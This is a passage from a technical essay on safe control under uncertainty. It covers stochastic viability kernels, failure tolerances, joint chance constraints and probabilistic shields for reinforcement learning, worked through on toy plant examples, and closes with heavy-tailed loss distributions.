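Doyen and De Lara prove this for systems with independent, identically distributed disturbances. They call the set the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β = 1 − ε and let the constraint set vary with time and the disturbance. One run of the recursion gives the kernels for every ε. In a finite MDP, V_H(s) is 1 exactly when some policy is certain to survive H steps, so the level set for ε = 0 is K_H, the set that remains after H rounds of the exact recursion.

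Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that neither randomising nor using information about the past can improve on the best policy of this kind, though that policy may need to depend on how many steps remain.

In the original three-state example, V is 1 at Home and 0.9 at Exposed for every horizon of at least one step. The epsilon-kernel is Home alone if ε is below 0.1, and it includes Exposed from 0.1 upwards. In the leaky plant,

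V_H(Home) = 0.999999^(H − 1),

which is about 0.990 for 10,000 steps. Home is therefore epsilon-viable over that horizon at a tolerance of 1 per cent. Exposed is not, since its survival probability is only about 0.891.

The exponent is H − 1 because, with one step left, the safest action at Home is "reach". It can lead only to Home or Exposed, neither of which is a failure state, whereas "hold" might lead to Failed. The danger in Exposed comes one step later, after the horizon has ended, so it isn't counted. The effect on the probability is negligible here, but it can matter over short horizons. A designer can remove it by requiring the plant to end at Home, a stricter final constraint that Doyen and De Lara's formulation allows.

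Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, also compute the lowest survival probability over all policies by replacing the maximum with a minimum. This shows whether policies need to be restricted at all. In the original plant, even an operator who always reaches has less than a 1 per cent chance of failure in the first 101 steps from Home, so every policy is acceptable at that tolerance and horizon.

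Enforcing a tolerance during a run takes more than a list of permitted states. Unlike with the exact kernel, staying inside the epsilon-kernel is neither sufficient nor necessary to keep the failure probability within ε. With ε = 0.1, the epsilon-kernel contains both Home and Exposed, so an operator of the original plant who always reaches stays inside it until the moment of failure, and still fails almost surely. With ε = 0.01, it contains only Home, but an operator who reaches once and then holds forever fails with probability only 0.0001, even though the run may pass through Exposed.

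### An example recomputed

Doyen and De Lara illustrate the recursion with the system described earlier, in which a number x must stay in {−1, 0, 1}, the controller adds 1 or −1 at each step, and a disturbance adds 1 or −1 with probability p each. Its exact kernel is empty. From 1 or −1, the best control moves x back towards 0. From 0, either control is equally good. Writing aₙ for the survival probability from 1 or −1 and bₙ for the one from 0, the dynamics give

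aₙ₊₁ = 2p aₙ + (1 − 2p) bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = (1 − 2p) aₙ + p bₙ,

with a₀ = b₀ = 1. For p = 1 per cent and 40 steps, the survival probability is about 82.0 per cent from 1 or −1 and 81.7 per cent from 0.

For a start at 0, the paper gives the probability of staying in the set for 40 steps as 67 per cent, but the correct figure is about 82 per cent. One row of the paper's transition matrix swaps the coefficients p and 1 − 2p of the second equation. With the printed row, x nearly always stays at 0 and faces a 1 per cent risk at every step, which gives 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. But the controller has to move, so x spends only about half its time at 0 and faces the risk about 20 times, which gives 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Three of the paper's nine simulated paths leave the set, but this is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because three or more would leave about 22 per cent of the time at the correct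 one.

The corrected numbers also show that an epsilon-kernel can change abruptly as the tolerance rises. Over 40 steps, it is empty at a tolerance of 17 per cent, contains only 1 and −1 at 18.1 per cent, and is the whole constraint set at 19 per cent.

### Surviving forever

In a finite MDP, the highest probability of avoiding failure forever equals the highest probability of reaching the exact kernel K before failing.

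One direction is easy. An operator can follow the policy most likely to reach K and switch on arrival to viable actions, which keep the system in K forever. The probability of surviving forever is therefore at least the probability of reaching K.

The other direction follows from the earlier result that, under any policy, a system starting outside K almost surely reaches K or F. Runs that never fail must therefore reach K, except for a set with probability zero, so the probability of never failing is at most the probability of reaching K.

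A lemma in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) leads to the same result. An end component is a set of states in which the system can remain forever and reach any state from any other. Under any policy, with probability 1, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component. If the run never fails, this component contains no failure state, so all its states are viable.

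In the original plant, the best chance of reaching Home from Exposed is 0.9, so the best chance of surviving forever is also 0.9. In the leaky plant, K is empty and cannot be reached, so the best chance of surviving forever is zero. The leaky plant's infinite-horizon epsilon-kernel is therefore empty for every ε below 1. When a system's exact kernel is empty, allowing a small failure probability can help only over a finite horizon.

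Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the same two cases for systems with continuous states. Either the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, in which case the survival probability is the probability of reaching that region safely, or the survival probability is zero. They do not require the safe set to be bounded, but the second case can fail when it is unbounded. For example, a system that drifts outwards forever, with a risk that halves at every step, has a positive chance of surviving even though no region is completely safe. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, states the result for compact safe sets.

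That survey also listed the computation of these never-left regions in continuous systems as an open problem. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* finds such regions for systems without control by searching for a function v that is negative everywhere outside the safe set and satisfies

v(next state) ≥ γ v(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

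for every safe state and every possible disturbance. If v is non-negative now, it is non-negative at the next step as well, so the system stays among the safe states where v ≥ 0. The rest of the problem is to bound the probability of reaching this region within a finite number of steps, which is much easier than reasoning about an infinite future directly.

The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose an operator must choose a whole number i at every step and fails with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Every choice carries some risk, so the exact kernel is empty. But an operator who chooses 10, then 11, then 12 and so on fails with a total probability of at most 2⁻⁹. An operator who repeats any finite pattern of choices eventually fails with probability 1. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) proves that in some MDPs of this kind, policies with finite memory survive with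 probability zero, so near-optimal policies need infinite memory.

Having infinitely many choices can also mislead a designer in the opposite direction. The earlier dial, which has no zero setting, allows survival for any finite time but not forever. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues prove in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) that the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value exactly when their limit satisfies the same one-step equation. The dial's limit does not satisfy it, because the limit is 1 at the starting position but 0 at every setting the operator can pick.

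### The long-run survival rate

When the kernel is empty, operators still want to know which policy lasts longest. If a stationary policy is in use, let Q be its matrix of transition probabilities among the safe states only. Its rows can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of failing at the next step. For a starting distribution μ, the probability of surviving n steps is

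μ Qⁿ 1,

where 1 is a column of ones. If the policy can lead from any safe state to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle, this probability eventually shrinks by a constant factor Λ at each step, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use log Λ as their measure of safety. The same quantity appears in *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward* (2015), which looks for the slowest achievable exit from a set of states. *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026) treats the opposite task of leaving a set as quickly as possible.

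For Doyen and De Lara's example with p = 1 per cent, Λ is about 0.9950, so the system loses about half a per cent of its survival probability at each step, consistent with its average lifetime of 200 steps. In the leaky plant, the factor is 0.999999 if the operator always holds and about 0.9999 if the operator always reaches.

| Horizon in steps | Survival when always holding | Survival when always reaching |
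|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

Survival probability can be bounded roughly without eigenvalues. If no policy can survive n steps from any state with probability above b, then no policy can survive kn steps with probability above bᵏ. In Doyen and De Lara's example, the best two-step survival probability is 0.9902. Its 20th power gives an upper bound of 0.821 for 40 steps, very close to the exact 0.820 from state 1 or −1. Tkachev and colleagues use the first horizon at which b falls below 1 in their analysis of when such recursions converge.

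To maximise the survival rate, Lin and colleagues rewrite the task as a risk-sensitive control problem, in which the objective is the expected exponential of a total reward. Let d(s, a) be the probability that action a, taken in state s, keeps the system safe for one more step. The probability of surviving a sequence of steps is the expected product of these probabilities, calculated for a modified system that removes every transition to an unsafe state and rescales the other probabilities. Since a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, log d(s, a) can serve as the reward for each step.

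The method has separate emergency and regular controls. The emergency control maximises the survival rate against the worst regular action, while the regular control minimises an average running cost. That average covers only runs that stay safe, so it does not penalise failures, and the plant's safety depends on the emergency control.

The survival rate does not reflect risks at the start of a run. In the leaky plant, an operator who always holds at Home has the same rate from Home and from Exposed, although starting at Exposed carries an immediate 10 per cent chance of failure. In the original plant, the best rate from Exposed is 1, because some runs survive forever. A survival rate should therefore be reported with the survival probability over a stated horizon.

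### Joint chance constraints

So far the aim has been to survive as long as possible. Under a joint chance constraint, which the first section introduced, the aim is to find the best-performing policy among those that fail with probability at most ε. The constraint is "joint" because ε limits the probability of failure over all steps together.

The current state may not show whether the run has already been unsafe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, therefore add a binary variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. The probability of a safe run is then the variable's expected final value, so it can be added to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary dynamic programming solves this penalised problem, and a linear programme finds the right multiplier and the exact solution.

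The best policy may be a mixture of two deterministic ones. The controller picks one of them at random before the first step and follows it for the whole run. Schmid and colleagues report that no policy that randomises during the run can do better.

Suppose the operator of the original plant wants to maximise total undiscounted output over 10,000 steps and accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, which has no penalty beyond lost output. Failing early loses more output than failing late, so the best plan is to take the risks at the end. The operator holds for 9,899 steps and reaches in each of the last 101, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00994. To use up the remaining tolerance, the operator starts reaching one step earlier with a probability of about 0.59. This plan produces about 200 units more than always holding.

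In systems that can recover from a violation, further violations no longer affect the constraint once the binary variable has dropped to zero, so the best policy ignores safety for the rest of the run. A designer who cares about later violations needs an additional cost for them.

### Per-step and whole-run tolerances

A tolerance of 1 per cent is much stricter when it applies to a whole run than when it applies to each step. If a machine jams in 1 per cent of steps, independently, and restarts each time, the probability of a jam meets the limit at every step, but the probability of at least one jam in 100 steps is 63 per cent. If failure is absorbing, this particular ambiguity disappears, because the probability of being in the failure set at step H is the probability of having failed by then.

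A designer can also limit the conditional risk at each step. If, whatever has happened so far, a system that is still safe fails at the next step with probability at most δ, its survival probability over H steps is at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. To guarantee a whole-run tolerance of ε, it is therefore enough to choose

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H),

or roughly ε/H. A tolerance of 1 per cent over 10,000 steps allows about one in a million per step, which the leaky plant just meets if its operator always holds.

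This limit is sufficient but far from necessary. In the original plant, an operator can choose "reach" 100 times and still have a failure probability below 1 per cent. A limit of one in a million per step would rule that out, because the risk of failure once in Exposed is 10 per cent. As with the exact kernel, a check that looked only at the next step would permit "reach" but then permit no action in Exposed.

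Barrier functions offer a better way to add up risk over steps. A stochastic barrier function B assigns each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 in the failure set. If the expected value of B rises by at most β per step from any safe state, then the probability of failure within H steps is at most

B(s₀) + βH.

For the policy that always reaches in the original plant, let B be 0 at Home, 0.1 at Exposed and 1 at Failed. The expected rise in B is 0.0001 from Home and zero from Exposed, where the value of 0.1 already accounts for the risk of retreating. The bound on the failure probability is therefore 0.0001 per step, or 1 per cent over 100 steps, which is very close to the true figure. If B were also 0 at Exposed, the expected rise from there would be 0.1, and the bound would be useless after ten steps, when it reaches 1.

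Laurenti and Lahijanian find the same sensitivity in a random walk that starts between −0.25 and 0.25, must stay between −1 and 1, and moves at each step by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A barrier function that is zero everywhere inside the interval guarantees nothing over ten steps, because half of all moves from the edge lead outside. An optimised polynomial guarantees a survival probability of at least 0.8275. The true probability is about 0.99 even from the worst starting point, so even this bound greatly overstates the risk. Such bounds on the failure probability grow linearly with the horizon and become useless once they reach 1.

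### Choosing the tolerance and the horizon

The recursion shows which tolerances are achievable. In the leaky plant, the lowest possible failure probability is about one in a million per step, so a tolerance of 0.1 per cent is achievable for at most about 1,000 steps. If the owner needs 10,000 steps at that tolerance, the plant needs a better "hold" action, because no policy can meet the tolerance with the current one.

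With a tolerance, the kernel no longer depends on whether a tiny probability is exactly zero, but computing it requires good estimates of the probabilities. If the true leak probability per step is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the probability of surviving 10,000 steps falls from 0.990 to 0.905, and Home no longer meets a tolerance of 1 per cent. When random noise can push the state out of bounds, the result also depends on how heavy the noise's tails are.

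Doyen and De Lara observe that accepting a confidence level below 100 per cent, such as 90 or 99 per cent, implicitly treats some extreme events as irrelevant. This is a substantial assumption for catastrophic risks. For a given ε, the epsilon-kernel is the same whether failure loses a week's output or destroys a city, so the choice of ε has to take the size of the loss into account.

The tolerable failure probability also depends on the number of systems. A company with 1,000 independent plants, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, should expect ten failures and will almost certainly have at least one. If even one failure would be a disaster, the 1 per cent tolerance must apply to the whole fleet, so each plant's chance of failure can be only about 1 in 100,000.

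The natural horizon is how long the system will be exposed to the danger, which may be much longer than the planning period. With hourly steps, 10,000 steps last about 14 months. A leaky plant that just meets a 1 per cent tolerance over each such period has about a 16 per cent chance of failing within 20 years.

For systems with no planned end date, designers often use a horizon that moves forward with time. Resilience research suggests a different approach for systems that can recover after leaving the constraint set. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* treats the states in the stochastic viability kernel as robust, meaning that the system is likely to keep its desired properties for a long time. It measures resilience as the highest probability of returning to a robust state within a set time after a disturbance. Its example is a lake that can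 become overloaded with nutrients, where leaving the desired condition is harmful but not permanent.

When failure is permanent, replanning over a moving horizon can make the tolerance ineffective. An operator of the original plant who discounts future output would use up a 1 per cent tolerance early, by reaching on the first 100 visits to Home and holding from then on. If the operator recomputes this plan at every step with a fresh 1 per cent, the first action is always "reach", so the plant fails almost surely even though every plan satisfies the constraint. Without discounting, the 10,000-step plan always begins with "hold", so an operator who keeps recomputing it never reaches. To limit the risk of the whole run, the operator has to track how much of the tolerance earlier actions have used.

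## Shields that allow some risk

The most obvious shield allows any action after which some policy can still keep the probability of failure at or below ε. It does not track how much of this tolerance earlier actions have used, though a shield could. In the three-state example with ε = 0.1, Home and Exposed are both epsilon-viable, so the shield never blocks "reach", even though always reaching destroys the plant almost surely.

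Koenighofer and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1 and a policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. They still favour shields that allow the action whenever a safe continuation exists, and acknowledge that the agent may then take it at every step and break the limit. They object that keeping count restricts an agent because of past risks even after those risks have turned out well. This objection is reasonable if the limit applies afresh from each step. It does not help an owner who wants to limit the risk of the whole run, because that risk includes the runs in which earlier risks turned out badly.

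A shield can keep track of total risk by giving each step its own allowance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the allowances sum to at most ε, the shielded policy fails with probability at most ε. The shield needs a safe fallback policy that also meets the limit from every starting state. In the original plant with ε = 0.1, a designer could allow a risk of 0.0001 at each of the first 1,000 steps and none afterwards, so the operator could choose "reach" up to 1,000 times. Allowances that start at 0.05 and halve at every step have the same total, but they permit "reach" only in the first nine steps.

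### Delta-shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. Let m(a) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve after action a, and let m* be the smallest m(a) in the current state. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, a delta-shield allows a if

δ m(a) ≤ m*.

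At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as risky as those, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. This relative standard always leaves the agent at least one action, even in states where every action is dangerous and an absolute limit might leave none.

The rule does not bound the total probability of failure, because m(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make failure likely. In the leaky plant, where even "hold" fails once in a million steps, the lowest achievable probability of failure over 10,000 steps is about 0.00995 after "hold" and 0.01005 after "reach". These values are so close that a delta-shield with δ = 0.9 allows "reach". If the shield uses a 10,000-step horizon at every step, the operator can choose "reach" every time, and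 the plant then fails within 10,000 steps with probability 0.63 instead of 0.01.

In the original plant, the same shield is too strict. The safest action at Home carries no risk, so m* is zero and any positive δ rules out "reach", as a zero-tolerance shield does. An additive version, which limits the difference between m(a) and m*, avoids this problem. But if the permitted difference is 0.001, it allows "reach" on every visit, and the plant fails almost surely.

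Heck and colleagues prove that, for every δ and every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, a delta-shield can allow actions that exceed the tolerance and can block actions unnecessarily. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and δ = 0.5. If the safest action fails with probability 0.1 and another fails with probability 0.2, the shield allows the second action even though its risk exceeds the tolerance. If the safest action never fails and the other fails with probability 0.1, the shield blocks the other action even though no policy could exceed the tolerance.

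Delta-shields can still prevent many accidents. Jansen and colleagues tested one on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player must collect dots without being caught by ghosts. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model of the ghosts accumulate over longer horizons. Over 300 training games in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent with one ghost, from 4 to 40 per cent with two, and from 1 to 7 per cent with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

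### Why safety and permissiveness conflict

When the tolerance lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged in all MDPs, although this is possible at zero tolerance. Heck and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. At a tolerance of 0.5, it amounts to a fair coin toss followed by one decision. Whichever side comes up, the agent can take a risky action, which always leads to failure, or a safe action, which never does. A policy meets the limit if it takes the risky action for at most one side of the coin.

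Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the risk only on heads. If the shield allows the action, it must block the risky action on tails, since a policy that takes the risk on both heads and tails always fails. But blocking it on tails interferes with the safe policy that takes the risk only on tails.

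The shield observes only one run, but the probability of failure depends on what the policy would do in all of them. The same argument works for other tolerances if the probabilities are changed. For a tolerance of 0.1, suppose each branch has probability 0.05, the run fails immediately with probability 0.05, and it ends safely otherwise. The failure probability is then 0.1 if the policy takes the risk on one branch and 0.15 if it takes the risk on both.

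The same conflict arises in the three-state example at a tolerance of 0.1. The operator could use the tolerance in either of these ways:

- **Stop after an accident:** reach until the plant first overheats, then hold forever. The plant almost surely overheats once, and "retreat" then fails with probability 0.1.
- **Stop after a fixed number:** reach 1,053 times, however often the plant overheats, then hold forever. The failure probability is just under 0.1.

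A shield that leaves both plans unchanged also allows a mixture of them. If the plant overheats during the first 1,053 uses of "reach", the operator continues to the 1,053rd use and then stops. Otherwise the operator keeps reaching until the plant overheats. In every run, the operator does exactly what one of the two safe plans prescribes, but the mixture fails with probability 0.135.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

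A shield that evaluates a policy from a single run needs an assumption about how the agent acts in situations the run has not visited. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, based on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic shield, based on the assumption that it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the incurred risk,

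Σₖ P(hₖ) [ Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ) ].

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and P(hₖ) is the probability that the agent reaches it under the choices made so far. The choice dₖ may be a single action or a random mixture of actions. V_min(sₖ) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state sₖ, and Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest achievable after choice dₖ. The term in brackets is the risk that the choice adds. The shield allows a new choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ε − V_min(s₀). Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

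The pessimistic shield counts incurred safety instead:

Σₖ P(hₖ) [ V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ) ],

where V_max and Q_max are the highest probabilities of failure. It allows a choice only if the total, including that choice, is at least V_max(s₀) − ε.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes two decisions in a row, each with an optional action that has a 10 per cent chance of immediate failure. A further 10 per cent risk at the end is unavoidable. The overall failure probability therefore lies between 10 and 27.1 per cent, and the tolerance is 20 per cent. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first risk. If it then avoids the second risk, its overall failure probability is 14.5 per cent, so the optimistic shield allows the toss. The pessimistic shield blocks the toss because the probability rises to 23.05 per cent if the agent takes the second risk.

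The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it offers only weak safety, meaning that the choices in any one run are consistent with some safe policy. Different runs may match different safe policies, as in the mixture above. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but is only weakly permissive. It may interfere whenever the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy.

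In the three-state example with a tolerance of 0.01, the optimistic shield can exceed the limit tenfold. If the plant has not yet overheated, k uses of "reach" incur a risk of

0.1 × (1 − 0.999ᵏ),

which stays within the limit for 105 uses. If the plant overheats earlier and recovers, the probability of that history is about a thousand times smaller, so further uses of "reach" add almost nothing to the total. Even infinitely many would add less than 0.0001. In nearly all such runs the shield lets the operator reach forever, and the plant eventually fails. An operator who always tries to reach therefore destroys the plant with probability of about 10 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.1, the incurred risk never exceeds the limit in any run, so the shield never blocks "reach" and failure is almost certain.

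The pessimistic shield never allows "reach" in this plant if the tolerance is below 1. Holding adds no incurred safety, because a reckless operator who has held for any length of time could still reach at every step from then on and destroy the plant almost surely.

### Saturated shields

A safe shield has to block some safe policies, but usually fewer than the pessimistic shield blocks. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on heads, and another only on tails. Others split the tolerance, allowing the risky action with probability up to p on heads and up to 1 − p on tails.

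In the three-state example with a tolerance of 0.1, one saturated shield allows "reach" until the first overheating and never afterwards. Another allows the plan of choosing "reach" 1,053 times. The designer must therefore decide which safe policies to favour, a decision that never arises at zero tolerance.

Saturated shields always exist, but the general proof gives no method for finding one. Heck and colleagues approach them using a log of what the agent tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and consider the logged choices one at a time. They add a choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the tolerance. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little tolerance for a valuable one later.

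The shield can also learn online by updating between episodes. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it in later episodes. Updating during an episode would be faster but unsafe. In the coin-toss example, a shield that started with no record would approve the risky action whichever way the coin landed. The agent would then always fail, even though each approval would look safe within its own run.

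### Tests of the shields

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem with a limited battery, and two drone-delivery tasks. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and each had a policy that could avoid failure completely. The table shows the results at a tolerance of 20 per cent for a greedy agent, which maximised reward and ignored safety. In cells with two figures, the first is the probability of failure and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The last column is for a shield built from a log of a million steps.

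| Task | No shield | Zero tolerance | Additive delta-shield | Optimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 100% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 16.5%; 100% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 24.2%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 58.6%; 97% | 20.0%; 74% |

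The shield built from a log kept every failure probability within the tolerance and allowed far more choices than the zero-tolerance shield, especially in the corridor and drone tasks. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same choices as the zero-tolerance one. So did the original delta-shield, because the lowest achievable risk was zero. The additive delta-shield did very well on the larger drone task, but in power management it let the agent fail 48 per cent of the time.

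The optimistic figure for power management is probably too low. That shield allowed practically every choice, so the agent should have failed about as often as it did without a shield. The optimistic and online results are estimates from simulated 50-step episodes, which can miss later failures, while the other results were calculated exactly.

The online shield allowed 54 per cent of the greedy agent's choices in the smaller drone task and 73 per cent in the larger one. Learning online required relatively little computation. The shield processed about 700 to 1,800 choices per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-tolerance shield.

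Shields that depend on the full history learn slowly if the agent rarely repeats itself. In the smaller drone task, the shield learned from the log of a million steps allowed 72 per cent of a randomly acting agent's choices, the same as the zero-tolerance shield. A version that used only the current state allowed 81 per cent at the same tolerance, with a failure probability of 2.7 per cent. But ignoring the history can also leave some of the allowed risk unused. For the greedy agent in the larger drone task, this version allowed no more choices than the zero-tolerance shield.

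### Risk allowances carried in the state

The conflict between safety and permissiveness disappears if the agent declares in advance how it will divide the tolerance among the possible outcomes. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this declaration into the MDP. Each state carries an allowance q, which starts at the tolerance ε. With every action, the agent also assigns an allowance q(s′) to each possible next state s′. For a single action a, the shield requires

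Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) q(s′) ≤ q.

Each q(s′) must also be at least the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′. If the agent randomises, the shield applies the first condition to the average over the agent's actions.

These conditions guarantee that the total probability of failure is at most ε. A failure state must have an allowance of 1, and the expected allowance never rises from one step to the next. If the agent failed with probability above ε, the failures alone would raise the expected allowance above its starting value.

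In the coin-toss example, an agent with an allowance of 0.5 can assign 1 to heads and 0 to tails, or the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Both safe policies are therefore available. The impossibility theorem applies to the shields of Heck and colleagues because they do not receive the allowances assigned to branches that the run never visits.

In the three-state example with ε = 0.1, an operator who chooses "reach" can assign an allowance of 0.1 to each of Home and Exposed. If the plant overheats, "retreat" has a 10 per cent chance of leading to Failed, which needs an allowance of 1. This uses up the whole 0.1, so a plant that recovers returns to Home with an allowance of zero. The operator can then only "hold", which gives the plan of stopping after an accident.

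An operator who wants to continue reaching after an accident has to reserve some of the risk allowance for that case. To return to Home with an allowance of 0.1, the operator needs 0.19 in Exposed, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The operator must then set aside slightly more for Exposed at each "reach", and after the first one the allowance at Home falls from 0.1 to about 0.09991. A damage budget falls only when damage occurs, whereas the operator has to divide a risk allowance before the outcome is known.

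Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in this enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one, if the minimum failure probabilities are exact. A program that can only approximate these probabilities must use upper bounds. Ordinary value iteration approaches them from below, so stopping it early would underestimate them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. If some policy has a failure probability strictly below the tolerance, the loss of reward shrinks to zero as the bounds tighten.

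The method requires knowledge of the transition probabilities that affect safety. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend it to cases where these probabilities are only known to lie within a set. They prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows a policy if and only if it is safe for all probabilities in that set.

The 2025 paper tested the method on six simulated tasks with tolerances from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The tasks included avoiding bombs or lava on a grid, managing a media buffer and playing a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded learner stayed within the tolerance throughout training in every task. It came close to the maximum reward in the four bomb and lava tasks. In the lava tasks, though, it learned much more slowly than an unshielded learner, which could take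 the dangerous direct route.

Two standard constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, learned to respect the limits but earned considerably less reward. The paper suggests that very strict limits slow these methods down. With the limit raised to 50 per cent, CPO found the best policy in two of the simpler tasks, but still more slowly than the shielded learner. The comparison favours the shield because it received the safety-relevant probabilities in advance, while the other methods had to learn about danger from experience.

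The enlarged MDP is also harder to learn in, because the allowance is continuous and the agent has to choose one for every possible next state as well as an action.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar allowance without requiring a model, but its conditions hold only approximately, and it limits expected discounted cost, which is a much weaker guarantee for a long-lived system. An allowance of 0.01 would let the operator of the original plant reach forever, as would the discounted cost budget discussed earlier.

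## Heavy-tailed losses and heavy-tailed disturbances

The shields and tolerances described so far limit how often a system fails, and the break-even penalty is calculated as if the loss from failure were known. Heavy-tailed distributions complicate both. The loss after a failure, the disturbances that move the state, and the cost that builds up over a run can each be heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed loss doesn't change the viability kernel, but unbounded disturbances can make it empty.

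### Power-law tails

A random quantity X has a power-law tail with index α if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C x^(−α)

for some constant C. Doubling x then divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. With an index of 3 the factor is 8. For a standard Gaussian, going from 4 to 8 divides the probability by about 50 billion.

The index determines which averages are finite. Values near x contribute to the average of Xᵏ in proportion to x^(k − α − 1), and their total is finite only if k is less than α. The mean is therefore finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. A sample's average is always finite, but if α is 1 or less, it doesn't converge as the sample grows, because ever larger values keep raising it.

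Some heavy tails do not follow a power law. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) calls a tail "fat" if it approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. This definition includes the lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite.

### A random loss from failure

Suppose that the loss L in the three-state example follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a minimum of 1,000:

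P(L > x) = (1,000/x)^α for x ≥ 1,000.

Its mean is 1,000α/(α − 1) if α is above 1. An operator who maximises expected return needs only this mean, and always reaches if it is below the break-even penalty of 20,093, which is the case when α is above 20.093/19.093, or about 1.052.

| Tail index | Mean loss | Best policy by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | Always reach |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | Always reach |
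| 1.06 | 17,667 | Always reach |
| 1.05 | 21,000 | Always hold |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Always hold |

Hardly any realistic record of failures would be enough to distinguish a Pareto index of 1.05 from one of 1.06. The median loss is 1,935 at 1.05 and 1,923 at 1.06, and the 99th percentile is about 80,000 and 77,000 respectively. The usual estimate of the index α from n losses has a standard error of about α/√n, so separating the two values by two standard errors would take some 44,000 failures. With 30 failures, the standard error is 0.19, so an estimate of 1.05 would be compatible with an index of 1.43, at which the mean loss is about 3,300, and with one of 0.67, at which it is infinite.

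The average of past losses doesn't help much either. At a tail index of 1.05, the worst one-in-a-million failures account for just over half of the mean loss, so an operator who has seen a thousand failures has probably seen none of the ones that contribute most of it.

The kernel does not depend on L, so it is Home alone at every index.

CVaR has the same difficulty as the mean. For a single "reach", CVaR at β = 0.99 is a hundred times the mean loss, which is 210 at an index of 1.05 and infinite at an index of 1 or below. VaR at β = 0.99 is still zero, and even at β = 0.99999 it is only 1,000 × 10^(1/α), or 10,000 at an index of 1. Once the mean is infinite, any finite limit on CVaR rules out "reach", but a limit on VaR can still permit it however heavy the tail is.

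At that point a CVaR limit agrees with the kernel, but an infinite mean also prevents expected value from ranking risky policies. Reaching once and reaching forever both have an expected return of minus infinity. In the leaky plant, where "hold" itself fails once in a million steps, every policy has that expected return. Expected value then gives the operator no reason to prefer holding, although holding makes failure about a hundred times less likely per step. The survival probabilities used in epsilon-viability still rank the policies correctly, because they do not depend on L.

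### The dismal theorem

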